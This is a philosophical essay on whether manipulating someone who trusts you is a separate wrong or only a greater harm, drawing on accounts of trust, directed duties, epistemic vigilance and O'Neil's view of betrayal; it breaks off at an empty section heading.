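# Is manipulation by someone you trust a separate wrong or only a greater harm?

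## The question and the concepts it needs

Manipulation is influence over another person that uses neither force nor honest argument. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, counted it as a large share of the wrongs that people commonly do to one another, above all to friends and loved ones, and noted that people who would never rob or assault anyone often manipulate others. When the manipulator is a friend, a doctor or an adviser, the victim tends to complain of betrayal as well as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what the complaint of betrayal refers to.

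Suppose a stranger at a railway station tells a woman that a thief has taken his wallet and that he must get to his daughter in hospital. She lends him five hundred pounds. He has no daughter, and he keeps the money. A year later, a friend of twenty years phones her with the same false story, borrows the same sum and keeps it too. She will be angry with the stranger, but she will say that the friend betrayed her. What did the friend do that the stranger did not?

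Perhaps the friend committed the same kind of wrong as the stranger but did more harm. The victim's guard was down, so the lie worked more easily, and she lost a friendship along with the money. Or perhaps the friend broke a duty to her that the stranger never had. To state either answer exactly, we need a few concepts, beginning with manipulation.

### Manipulation, and why harm does not explain it

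*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most definitions of manipulation into three families. The first defines it as influence that bypasses the target's reason, for example because the target never notices it. The second defines it as trickery, in which the manipulator leads the target into a false belief, a groundless suspicion or more guilt than the fault deserves. The third defines it as pressure too weak to count as coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug.

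Each family leaves out clear cases. A teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody. Iago, who ruins Othello by feeding his suspicions, uses deceit and hardly any pressure. The philosopher Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's carelessness about whether his method gives the other person any reason to do what he wants. To cover all of these, manipulation can be defined as influence that is neither force nor honest reasoning, and that works by trickery, pressure or disregard for whether the target has good reasons.

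Closeness clearly gives a manipulator more power. A threat to sulk or withdraw friendship works only on someone who values the friendship, and a lie is more likely to work on a listener who sees no need to check it. It is less clear whether closeness changes what the manipulator does wrong, and the answer depends partly on why manipulation is wrong.

Few philosophers think harm alone explains why manipulation is wrong. Manipulation sometimes leaves its target better off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner begins to waver, and stays away only because an acquaintance manipulates her into it. He has done her good, and he may have been right to act, but it still seems that an honest way of helping her would have been morally better, if he had found one. If harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, an honest method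 with the same result would be no better.

Philosophers have also proposed that manipulation is wrong because it undermines the target's autonomy, or because it treats a person as a device to operate. Sophie Gibert defends the rights reduction, on which manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some other right, such as a right over one's body or property. Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that those terms vary with the relationship. Her suggestion bears most directly on the two loans, because a trick could break terms between old friends that never held between strangers on a platform. It leaves open the important question of whether friendship adds a new prohibition or makes the same one stricter.

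### Reliance and trust

A householder goes away in July and leaves a sprinkler on a timer to water the garden. The timer jams and the plants die. The next summer a neighbour promises to water them but does not bother, and the plants die again. The damage is the same and the householder is disappointed in both years, but only the neighbour, who broke a promise, owes an apology.

Philosophers use this kind of contrast to separate reliance from trust. Reliance is acting on the assumption that someone or something will do a certain thing, with no moral expectation attached. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. Her best-known illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down,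 because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, a customer may keep buying from the local shop because she counts on its guards and on the owner's wish for profit. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

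In 1994, Richard Holton described the difference between trust and mere reliance from the truster's side. On his account, to trust someone is to rely on him from the "participant stance", roughly the stance people take towards others whom they hold answerable. The truster is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails and grateful if he comes through. Someone who relies on a sprinkler has no good reason to feel betrayed when it fails.

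Later writers accept the contrast between trust and mere reliance but disagree about what explains it. Katherine Hawley, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out, doubted that goodwill has anything to do with it and appealed to a commitment instead. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, the eater is merely relying on the colleague. But if the two have been planning their lunches together, a colleague who brings nothing owes an apology. For Tallant (2022), to trust a person to do something is to rely on him to do it while believing that he ought to. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* questions whether trust involves reliance at all, on the ground that people rely on others for practical reasons and trust does not respond to such reasons.

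Most of these accounts treat trust as reliance joined to an expectation about the other person's goodwill, commitment or obligations, so that the truster can resent a failure. This shared definition is enough for comparing a friend with a stranger. By this definition, the woman at the station also trusted the stranger a little. Baier points out that people trust total strangers to give them honest directions. Both loans therefore involve trust, but the stranger's rests on a thin trust in common honesty, while the friend's rests on a thick trust built over twenty years.

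They also differ in another way. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that philosophers have failed to distinguish being let down from being betrayed. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down. An author who writes the promised paper but sends it to a rival journal may well leave the editor feeling betrayed, because their arrangement called for some loyalty. If that is right, part of what the woman holds against her friend may come from the loyalty that friendship demands rather than from trust as such. A doctor or a financial adviser makes a cleaner comparison, because people trust them without being friends with them.

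### What a directed duty adds

The suggestion that the friend broke a duty to her relies on the concept of a directed duty, which is a duty owed to a particular person. Breaking it wrongs that person. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017) gives the example of someone who promises Stephanie to help her move house and then stays at home. He has done wrong, and he has also wronged Stephanie. Other duties may not be directed in this way. For example, a landowner who fells an ancient tree for amusement perhaps does wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

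The direction of a duty matters in practice after someone breaches it. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the person who was owed the duty is the one who should receive apology and redress, and who has the power to forgive. Stephanie's new neighbours may think badly of the absent helper, but it would be odd for them to forgive him on her behalf.

Both men in the loan example broke a directed duty. The stranger lied to the woman and took her money, and he owes her an apology and five hundred pounds. So anyone who thinks the friend's act is special has to show not only that he wronged her but that her trust put him under some duty to her beyond the duties of honesty and repayment he shared with the stranger.

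### Two views and three claims

On the harm-only view, trust matters morally only because it makes manipulation more likely to succeed and more harmful to the victim. On the separate-wrong view, a person who exploits trust breaks a further duty to the person who trusted them, whatever harm results.

The harm-only view holds that trust adds only risk and harm to manipulation. Its defender can agree that manipulation is wrong even when it benefits its target, and that the stranger wronged the woman apart from any harm the lie did her. Arguments that harm doesn't always explain why manipulation is wrong therefore don't refute this narrower view.

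The harm-only view needs a limit on what counts as harm. In a passage on death that Fischer quotes in *Our Stories* (2009), Thomas Nagel observed that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed; it would be strange to think betrayal bad only because finding out about it hurts. This counts against reducing the wrong to the victim's later distress. But if being betrayed is itself a misfortune, defenders of the harm-only view could list it among the harms, and their view would no longer differ from its rival. To keep the two apart, harm has to mean a loss that one can describe without calling the act a betrayal: money, health, time, distress, a friendship gone, a new reluctance to confide in people.

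The everyday remark that it was worse coming from a friend can express three different claims:

- The act did more harm. The woman lent the money without asking questions, might have lent more, and had one friend fewer afterwards.
- One and the same wrong was graver in itself. A lie planned for months seems graver than a lie blurted out, even if both cost the listener the same, and a lie to someone who trusts the speaker might be graver in that way.
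- The friend committed a second wrong. He lied to her, and he also failed her trust.

*Betraying Trust* (O'Neil 2017) contains a clear model of a second wrong: stealing from a friend violates the friend's property rights and is also disloyal.

A defender of the harm-only view accepts the claim about harm but denies that the lie was graver in itself or that there was a second wrong. The separate-wrong view requires a second wrong. The claim that the lie was graver in itself is easy to overlook, and it belongs to neither view. Anyone who accepts it has given up the harm-only view, since trust now matters apart from risk and harm, but has not yet identified a further duty. So an argument can defeat the harm-only view without establishing the separate-wrong view.

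It is hard to tell whether someone has committed one graver wrong or two wrongs, but apologies offer some evidence. Suppose the friend repays the money and apologises fully for the lie, as he might to anyone he had lied to. If he still has something to answer for, he seems to have committed another wrong. But a single apology can also fall short because it omits what made the lie so grave, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It would help to find a case in which someone failed another's trust and did nothing else wrong. O'Neil argues that there are no such cases, because the duty that trust creates is a duty to respect some other duty. He still holds that it is a real duty, so the lack of such a case would not refute this form of the separate-wrong view.

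### Cases that separate the views

Ordinary betrayals are poor evidence, because harm and broken trust arrive together. Three kinds of case pull them apart.

One relevant case is betrayal without harm. Suppose a traveller leaves a sealed packet of letters with a friend, who reads them out of curiosity, reseals the packet and tells no one. The traveller never finds out and loses nothing. If she still has a complaint, it can't be based on harm. A defender of the harm-only view will answer that the friend put her secrets at risk, and that carelessness with other people's interests is wrong even when luck prevents the damage. This is a strong reply, because the harm-only view was always partly about the likelihood of harm. A convincing example therefore has to remove the risk as well as the loss. It also has to show that the complaint is about trust rather than privacy, since a burglar who read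 the same letters would have invaded the traveller's privacy just as much.

Harm can also occur without betrayal. Kant's neighbours might have missed an important appointment on the day he overslept, but they would have had no complaint against him. The same can happen when the person harmed trusts someone rather than merely relying on them. In an example from *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a climber trusts her partner with her life and falls because the partner drops the rope. The harm could hardly be greater, yet she does not feel betrayed as she falls. In *Trust*, Baier (1991) retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his small son to jump into a swimming pool and then fails to catch him; the boy goes on trusting his father for years. Such cases show that a greater loss does not make the charge of betrayal stronger. They rule out a simplistic version of the harm-only view, on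 which "betrayal" just means being badly hurt by someone close. They do not refute the harm-only view itself, because it concerns trust that a manipulator exploits, and neither the climber's partner nor the father manipulated anyone for gain.

The most direct comparison is between a trusted manipulator and an untrusted one who does equal harm. This equal-harm test checks whether the trusted one's victim has any further complaint. The two loans don't quite meet it, because the woman lost a friendship in only one of them. A fair version must also equalise that loss and the chance of success. Trust raises that chance by relaxing epistemic vigilance, the checks people run on what they hear and on who tells them.

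Comparisons of this kind have a known weakness, which Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity* using a pair of cases from James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objected that this argument works only if every moral factor contributes a fixed amount, whatever else is present. That assumption is doubtful. Brown gives the example of a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when he is vicious. On that view, comparing one pair of lives would not show what happiness contributes in other cases.

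Trust may work in a similar way. It seems to make honest dealing better and trickery worse, and it may worsen some kinds of trickery more than others. Even if a trusted and an untrusted swindler were equally bad in one comparison, trust could still matter in another. And if the victim in one comparison still had a complaint after accounting for harm, that would not show that every breach of trust leaves one. The cases that follow therefore range across broken promises, lies told by parents, the law of trusts, laboratory games and AI assistants. They separate trust from harm in different ways, so a result in one can be checked against the others.

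## Trust as added harm: the adviser and the cold caller

The harm-only view can explain much of what people say about betrayal without appealing to any special duty. Its case is clearest where money is almost all that is at stake. Suppose a retired teacher (the client) has £10,000 to invest. The adviser who has looked after her family's savings for fifteen years recommends a bond in a hotel that nobody will build. He knows the bond is worthless and plans to keep her money. A stranger telephones another retired teacher (the customer) and pushes the same bond, also planning to keep her money.

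If both buy, both will be furious, but only the client is likely to say that her adviser betrayed her. A defender of the harm-only view would say this is because the adviser's lie was much more likely to work and did more damage once it had.

### How trust lowers a listener's guard

The adviser's lie is more likely to work because trust relaxes the checks that make up epistemic vigilance. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that without such checks, humans could not safely depend on one another's word as much as they do. Other people know things we do not and are generally wrong no more often than we are. The main danger is that their interests rarely match ours exactly, and a lie sometimes serves those interests best.

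Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant has to be competent and well-meaning, and the same person may meet both conditions on one occasion but not on another. A dealer may give sound advice about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging trust case by case takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, and the client formed hers of the adviser years ago. The customer has no such impression of the caller, and this lack protects her better than listening for signs of a lie would. Research that Sperber and colleagues review found that even trained people are poor at spotting lies from behaviour, including the lies of three-year-olds.

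Listeners also check a claim's content against related beliefs, which they call up in order to understand it. Suppose both men promise 12 per cent a year without risk, and both women half remember that high returns come with high risk. According to Sperber and colleagues, a listener who thinks the source unreliable can reject the claim, while one who thinks him authoritative, and is not firmly convinced of her own belief, will correct the belief. So the cold caller's customer hangs up, while the adviser's client decides that she must have misunderstood bonds.

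Nguyen goes further in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, arguing that to trust someone to do something is to be disposed not to question whether they will do it. The truster immediately accepts that they will, and tends to dismiss doubts about whether she should accept this. She can still change her mind, but an ordinary reason for doubt will not make her reconsider. Nguyen's example is a patient who acts on a doctor's suggestion without checking the doctor's credentials or wondering what the doctor gains by selling the drug. People adopt this attitude because they cannot deliberate about everything. The client employs an adviser so that she doesn't have to read prospectuses herself, and if she checked all his work she would lose most of what she pays for.

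Sperber and colleagues think that some monitoring continues even under trust, much as people on a crowded street keep half an eye on one another without noticing. They say vigilance is the opposite of "blind trust", not of trust itself. The two accounts fit together if trust mainly affects what happens after the first check. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes vigilance as a quick check on every message, followed by an examination whose depth depends on the degree of trust. The client may be briefly surprised at 12 per cent, but she will not phone the regulator to check.

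Trust may also make lying more tempting. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a later reply to a critic, Sperber (2013) held that people speak honestly largely because their listeners watch for deception. If so, an adviser whose clients never check what he says has lost one reason to be honest. But he still has a reputation to lose, and the cold caller has none. Advisers may therefore cheat much less often than cold callers, but the harm-only view compares the two only in cases where they cheat.

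### The expected loss

Suppose the caller succeeds one time in ten and the adviser six times in ten. These figures are invented, but they make the structure of the argument plain. The expected loss from an attempt is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the sum at stake:

- Caller: 0.1 × £10,000 = £1,000
- Adviser: 0.6 × £10,000 = £6,000

So the adviser's attempt is six times as dangerous before either man speaks. This explains why we should worry more about dishonest advisers. It explains less well why, once both women have bought the bond, the client should blame her adviser more than the other woman blames the cold caller, since each has lost £10,000. A defender of the added-harm view can answer that we judge people partly by the risks they impose. We blame a driver more for passing a school at eighty miles an hour than at forty, even if he hits nobody.

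He can also point to harms that the sum leaves out. A client who would never give a stranger more than £10,000 might give her adviser £40,000, which raises the expected loss to £24,000. She takes fewer precautions, such as getting a second opinion or investing a small amount first. She also learns of the fraud late, because a ten-year bond gives her little sign that anything is wrong, and people can be slow to discount bad advice without such signs. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants learned to discount a consistently wrong AI adviser only when they saw the right answer after each question.

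The manipulation can also damage the client's trust in other people. Nguyen describes a crash in which another driver lost control on a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but could no longer do so without constant suspicion. The client may come to feel this way about her bank and her solicitor. If so, she will waste time on needless checks and turn down good advice. If these after-effects harm her by the equivalent of £5,000, but harm the customer, who already had a low opinion of cold callers, by only £1,000, the expected harm is £9,000 for the adviser (0.6 × £15,000) and £1,100 for the caller (0.1 × £11,000).

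Her pain on finding out is also a harm, so the defender may add it to the total. But, as Nagel's remark about discovering a betrayal implies, much of that pain comes from her belief that the adviser betrayed her, so the pain can't explain the belief.

The fraud of Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, fits this account well. His investors trusted him as a friend and financial adviser. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, quotes a description of how Madoff mixed the two roles. He entertained clients on his 55-foot fishing boat, and his support for causes such as the Special Olympics and a Manhattan theatre helped him build a "network of trust" that extended far into the Jewish community. On the harm-only view, all this led investors to ask fewer questions, which raised his success rate and the sums they handed over.

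Cogley is more interested in an asymmetry between Madoff and his victims. Suppose Madoff tells an investor that a deal will collapse unless she helps him. He is relying on her goodwill, much as she is relying on his. If she refuses, he may be disappointed, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. Cogley's explanation is that trusting someone includes believing that one is entitled to their goodwill, and a swindler is not entitled to his victim's. The size of the harm doesn't explain the asymmetry, because Madoff would have had no better claim to feel betrayed if her refusal had bankrupted him. The defender can reply that his view doesn't need to explain her refusal, since it wasn't manipulation and wronged nobody. But if investors were entitled to Madoff's goodwill in a way that he was not entitled to theirs, that entitlement might create a further duty.

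### Making the harms equal

Madoff's victims suffered broken trust and heavy losses together, so the equal-harm test needs an invented case. In this case, the caller's script also works six times in ten, so each man's attempt carries an expected loss of £6,000. The script uses a false deadline and arithmetic too quick to follow, because if it worked by winning the customer's trust, the test would compare two trusted men. Neither woman ever finds out that she was manipulated, which removes the after-effects as well. When the bond fails, each woman loses £10,000 and blames a bad year for hotels.

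The client still seems to have a complaint that the customer lacks, because the adviser was supposed to be on her side. O'Neil, who treats "But I trusted you" as a complaint that makes sense even without harm, would presumably agree.

However, the adviser also took fees for looking after her savings, and the caller did not, so her further complaint might be about a broken contract and not about trust. To test this, imagine a second client who pays the same adviser the same fees but has never trusted him. Her late husband chose him, and she has not got round to leaving. She usually reads every page, but one day she signs without looking and loses £10,000 on the same bond. The adviser has broken the same professional duty to both clients. It seems to me less clear here than in the first comparison that he has done something more to the one who trusted him, and it would be rash to rest the separate-wrong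 view on this case. The sceptical client would hardly say that he had betrayed her trust, but she might reasonably say that he had wronged her just as much.

The defender has another reply even if the feeling of a further wrong survives all these adjustments. In ordinary life, manipulation by trusted people does more damage, so people have learned to react to it more strongly. That learned reaction won't disappear just because a philosopher stipulates that the harms are equal. Someone standing on a glass floor at the top of a tower may be frightened even though she knows the glass will hold. Fear is a useful guide to the danger of heights in general, but her fear is not evidence that this floor is unsafe. Perhaps the sense of betrayal is likewise a usually reliable sign of harm that misleads us when the usual harm is missing.

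Nguyen's examples give this debunking reply some support. People who have lived through earthquakes speak of the ground betraying them, and one survivor called it "the ultimate treachery". The ground owed them nothing, so people can feel betrayed even when nobody has broken a duty. The feeling alone therefore can't show that the adviser broke one.

But a rule of thumb can explain a feeling that people disown more easily than a judgement that they stand by. The woman on the glass floor is afraid, but she believes that the floor is safe. However betrayed the earthquake survivors feel, they don't expect the ground to apologise, and Nguyen expressly declines to treat objects as open to moral criticism. In contrast, a person who accepts that the client and the customer lost the same amount may still judge, after thinking it over, that the adviser has more to answer for than the cold caller.

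The reply also threatens the defender's own view that the caller would have wronged the customer even if the hotel had been built and the bond had paid. If the harm that betrayal usually does explains away the judgement that it is a further wrong, the harm that lies usually do could equally explain away the judgement that a harmless lie is wrong at all. The defender needs a reason for rejecting the first judgement but not the second. He could reject both and say that only harm matters, but that is a much more radical position than the one he set out to defend.

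### The exhausted customer

If the sense of betrayal were a response to the harm people typically suffer when their guard is down, we would expect it whenever someone's guard is down. Suppose the caller drops his script and rings at eleven at night, when the customer has been up for two nights nursing her sick husband. He has learned that people in that state say yes six times in ten.

The customer's low vigilance has nothing to do with the caller. Checking takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that distraction can cut it short. They discuss an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted participants from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people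 automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards. Later experiments used statements whose falsehood would matter to the listener and did not find automatic acceptance, so his general conclusion is doubtful. Still, the customer needs to attend to the caller's claims to test them, and at that hour she can hardly attend to anything.

Her expected loss is £6,000, the same as the client's. She will rightly say that the caller took advantage of her, but she won't say that he betrayed her. Low vigilance and a high expected loss are therefore not enough for betrayal.

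A defender of the harm-only view can accept this. Perhaps "betrayal" is just our word for harm done through trust, as "pickpocketing" is our word for theft from a pocket. A pickpocket commits no extra wrong by choosing the pocket. But "burglary" is also a word for a kind of theft, and a burglar does commit an extra wrong, because he trespasses. The case of the exhausted customer shows that we use the word "betrayal" selectively, but not whether it is more like "pickpocketing" or "burglary".

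She also raises the possibility that deliberately using someone's weakness makes manipulation graver in itself. A caller who times his call to exploit a weakness seems worse than one who rings at noon with an equally effective script. If he is worse, the harm-only view is false. But the client's trust might be just one more weakness to use, and the adviser would then have committed one graver wrong rather than two separate wrongs.

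### When people follow advice they distrust

The expected-loss argument depends on people following advice more readily when they trust the person giving it. They often do, but in 2013 Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported six experiments, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, in which a warning about the adviser made people trust the advice less and follow it more.

The experimenters paired strangers, one as adviser and one as chooser. The chooser picked one of two lotteries, each with six prizes decided by the roll of a die. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98 per cent of people preferred it in a trial without advisers. In the first experiment, some advisers received a reward whatever the chooser picked. Of these, 93 per cent recommended A, and 93 per cent of their choosers took it. The other advisers received a reward only if the chooser picked B, and most of them recommended B. Some of these advisers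 had to disclose this incentive on the advice form, and the rest had to keep quiet about it. The chooser then read the form, which listed all the prizes, and decided while the adviser watched.

Later experiments changed one feature at a time. The table covers only choosers whose adviser had a conflict of interest and recommended the worse lottery.

| Experiment | Pairs in the whole experiment | What the experimenters varied | Choosers who took the worse lottery |
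|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Whether the adviser disclosed the conflict | 53% without disclosure, 81% with it |
| 2 | 62 | The same, with larger prizes | 36% without, 82% with |
| 3 | 72 | Who disclosed it | 52% when a note from the experimenters did, 84% when the adviser did |
| 4 | 126 | Whether the adviser knew that the chooser knew | 47% with a note the adviser did not know about, 72% with a note he knew about, 92% when he disclosed it himself |
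| 5 | 139 | Whether the chooser decided alone | Alone: 15% without disclosure, 59% with it. In front of the adviser: 28% without, 88% with, falling to 50% when choosers could reconsider alone |
| 6 | 66 | Disclosure again, but one prize in each lottery was known only to the adviser | 64% without, 87% with |

Disclosure did reduce trust. In the first experiment, choosers rated how far the adviser had put their interests first, giving him 2.86 on a five-point scale after disclosure and 3.35 without it. But disclosure also made them feel more pressure to help him and more discomfort at turning him down. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Once both know what the adviser stands to gain, the disclosure works like a request for a favour. The third and fourth experiments support that explanation, because choosers trusted the advice about equally little whoever disclosed the conflict,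 but followed it much more often when the adviser did. In a follow-up, *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain identified a second source of pressure, the worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias. People worry less about this when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict.

These results show that an adviser can become more dangerous as people trust him less, so someone who holds the harm-only view can't use trust as a measure of the danger. The results leave open whether long-standing trust raises compliance, because the participants were strangers playing for gift cards and chocolate bars, and the experimenters measured trust with a single question.

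They also suggest a case in which the adviser who does more harm betrays his client less. At the rates from the first experiment, an adviser who hides his commission on the worthless bond would cost his client £5,300 on average, and one who announces it would cost her £8,100. Yet the first client has the better claim to say that her adviser betrayed her. The defender will object that an adviser who openly declares his interest is hardly manipulating anyone, so the two are not comparable. That is fair if he declares it in good faith. But if he has read the research and mentions his commission because he knows that she will be too embarrassed to refuse, he is manipulating her through pressure, and more effectively than if he had kept quiet. Her complaint would be mainly that he took advantage of her good manners, even though he did more expected harm than the adviser who abused his client's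 trust.

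## Betrayal as a separate wrong: the promise to feed the mice

The adviser's client will say that she trusted him, and that this gives him more to answer for than bad advice and a lost £10,000. If she is right, we should be able to say what her trust required of him. O'Neil tries to do this, starting by separating two effects of trust that philosophers tend to confuse. Trust makes people ready to feel betrayed, which we can explain just by describing the attitude. But it also seems to make it possible to betray them, and to explain that we have to show that trust changes what the other person owes. Friendship has both effects. Friends are quick to feel betrayed, and a friend who behaves badly breaks obligations he would not have to a stranger. O'Neil asks whether trust can create an obligation of its own in the same way.

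### Five properties of the duty

He starts with the form of the duty and leaves its content for later. Suppose a woman trusts a colleague to fetch her from the airport. If the colleague can betray that trust, O'Neil argues, the duty she would break has to have five properties:

- It is special: only the colleague has it, and she owes it only to the woman who trusts her.
- It is specific: it requires the very thing she is trusted to do. She may betray the woman's trust by staying at home even if she sends a taxi.
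- It is exclusive: it requires nothing else. If the woman trusts her to turn up but has never trusted her near an open handbag, stealing from the handbag is a wrong but does not betray that trust.
- It is based on trust, so "you never trusted me" is always a defence.
- It is based on knowledge, because nobody can betray trust that she does not know about.

The argument that follows depends mostly on the requirement that the duty be specific, which is also the requirement easiest to doubt. O'Neil claims only that providing a substitute does not rule out betrayal, and that seems right. A father who promises to collect his daughter himself and then sends a driver has looked after her interests but may still have betrayed her trust. A traveller who finds a taxi waiting, paid for and on time, might well not speak of betrayal, but O'Neil's claim allows for such cases.

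### Reliance, goodwill and invitations

O'Neil tests several kinds of trust on one case. Andy is writing a dissertation that depends on his laboratory mice. He registers for a conference and relies on Sara, who also has access to the lab, to feed them while he is away. If nobody feeds them, they will die, and he will lose at least two years' work. Sara is not the lab's animal technician and has done nothing to encourage him to rely on her, but she finds out that he is counting on her.

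Sara may have a duty to do something, because the loss would be serious and she could prevent it. But Jonathan also knows about the mice and could help, so he may have the same duty, even though Andy isn't relying on him. Sara could also fulfill her duty by finding someone else to feed the mice, or by warning Andy while he can still make other plans. So her duty is the ordinary one to help people in trouble, which is neither special to her nor a specific duty to feed the mice herself. Andy's reliance matters only because it has put him in trouble.

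Perhaps mere reliance is not enough to give Sara a special duty to Andy, but his hoping for her affection would not oblige her to provide it. Suppose he relies on her because he expects her to be moved by concern for him once she sees that he needs her. He would like to be her friend, and a kindness from her would mean something to him whatever happened to the mice. If Sara had a duty to show him that kindness, it would be special, because Jonathan could save the dissertation but could not supply her kindness. The duty might even be specific, since a message saying that she would rather not come in would not convey much affection.

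The philosophers Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood argue that breaking a promise is wrong because it betrays trust that the promiser invited. O'Neil answers with an example. Sara tells Andy that she plans to come in and feed the mice, and that he should go ahead and register. She reserves the right to change her mind but thinks this very unlikely. If he goes ahead, her invitation gives her a special duty to him, so she owes him more than Jonathan does and should take more trouble to protect him. But this duty does not specifically require her to feed the mice, and she breaks no obligation if she changes her mind and warns him in good time.

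Now suppose Sara drops the reservation and promises to feed the mice. A warning is no longer enough, because she has to feed them. But the promise would bind her just as firmly if Andy accepted it without believing a word of it, so her duty is no longer based on trust. The same may be true of "You can count on me", which reserves nothing but isn't quite a promise. If it obliges Sara to feed the mice herself, it seems to do so because she gave her word, not because Andy trusts her.

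### From a favour to an honour

O'Neil concludes that trust cannot create a duty to feed the mice where there was none. It might still create a second-order obligation, which is an obligation to respect another obligation. A person can break it only by breaking the other one. Some promises work like this. A man who promises his brother not to steal from him already had a duty not to, and he can break the promise only by stealing from him. If Andy's trust obliges Sara to respect her promise, this new obligation requires whatever the promise requires. Sara breaks the promise even if she warns Andy in time that she won't feed the mice, so she also fails his trust.

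Andy's trust can create such an obligation only if, in trusting Sara, he regards her as already bound. O'Neil first considers therapeutic trust, which is meant to make someone trustworthy. Parents who leave an irresponsible teenager in charge of the house for a weekend may not expect to find it intact, but they decide to trust him anyway, for his own good. If Andy thinks Sara unreliable but relies on her promise in this spirit, he does her a favour, and she would be ungrateful to wrong him by breaking it.

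But gratitude for a favour forbids wronging the benefactor in any way. Suppose Sara feeds the mice and then borrows Andy's car without asking. She has been ungrateful, so on this account she has betrayed his trust, even though he never trusted her with the car. The account also implies that people can betray only a rather unusual kind of trust.

O'Neil's own answer starts from trust that includes a real expectation. Andy believes that Sara will keep her promise because she is, at least to a modest degree, reliably disposed to keep it. This belief honours her partly because nobody can simply decide to think another person trustworthy, and a good opinion that people could give at will would be no compliment. The belief must also give Sara the credit. In an example O'Neil borrows from Jason D'Cruz, parents think that the babysitter will look after their child only because her friends are unlikely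 to drop in. The parents expect the evening to go well, but this expectation does not honour the babysitter.

An honour demands less than a favour. An employee who got her job because her employer thought highly of her ought to live up to that opinion. But if the employer admired only her talent and knew she was lazy, she can be lazy and still live up to it. In the same way, Andy's belief that Sara will keep her promise calls on her to keep it and has nothing to do with his car. Only Sara has this duty, and she owes it only to Andy. She would not have it if he stopped trusting her, or if she did not know that he trusted her. So the duty has all five properties.

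On this account, if Sara lets the mice starve, she breaks her promise and also insults Andy by treating his good opinion as something she needn't live up to. Hiding the failure, say by faking the feeding log, doesn't remove the insult, because it shows that she wants to keep his good opinion but not that she cares about deserving it.

The two clients paid the same adviser the same fees, but only one trusted him. O'Neil calls the adviser's breach of professional duty a fiduciary betrayal, meaning a betrayal by someone bound to act for another's benefit, and points out that even a distrustful client can suffer one. On this account, only the client who thought well of the adviser can also say that he betrayed her trust.

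More surprisingly, it implies that both borrowers could have betrayed the lender's trust. O'Neil says that a traveller may trust a stranger at an airport not to run off with her luggage while she goes to the lavatory, and that if the stranger knows this, stealing it could betray her trust. By the same reasoning, the man at the station who invented a daughter in hospital betrayed the woman who lent him £500, provided that she really believed him honest and was not just taking a chance. The friend received a greater honour because she thought him far more reliable, but that is a difference of degree. If the friend did a different kind of wrong from the stranger, it was because of the friendship, not her trust.

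### What this concedes to reductive views

A drawback of making the duty second-order is that nobody can betray trust without committing some other wrong. Defenders of the rights reduction, who think manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some other right, should welcome this. Suppose a friend influences a woman in a way that infringes none of her rights and breaks no other duty to her. On O'Neil's account, her trust in him doesn't make that influence wrong, even if she mistakenly believes he owes her something. Similarly, if Andy only imagines that Sara promised, she has no duty to live up to his trust.

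O'Neil also accepts much of the harm-only view of trust. If a woman trusts someone not to steal her laptop, she may not back up her work. If that person exploits her trust and steals the laptop, she loses her work too, which makes the theft more serious. The harm-only view can explain this without adding another duty. But O'Neil disagrees with that view because he thinks the complaint "I trusted you" would still make sense if she had backed up every file the night before.

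His account may not rule out the reductive views. If Andy loses faith in Sara the day before he leaves, and she knows it, she is still bound by her promise but no longer has any trust to live up to. That is some evidence that she had two obligations, since one can remain without the other. But a liar could also tell the same lie on impulse instead of planning it, and we usually treat the planning as making the lie graver, not as a second wrong done to the listener. Someone who thinks that trust makes a broken promise graver in itself can treat Andy's trust in the same way.

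O'Neil's main reply compares trust with friendship. It would be odd to describe stealing from a friend as merely an unusually bad theft, because it is also disloyal. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because friends also owe one another time and support, and they can fail to give these without wronging each other in any other way. Such failures give us independent grounds for thinking that friendship creates duties. On O'Neil's account, a person can't break a duty created by trust without also committing some other wrong, so we have no similar evidence that trust creates duties. He has shown that the separate-wrong view is consistent and what a further duty would have to look like. Whether Sara commits two wrongs depends on whether she must answer separately for the insult to Andy.

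### Judas and the getaway driver

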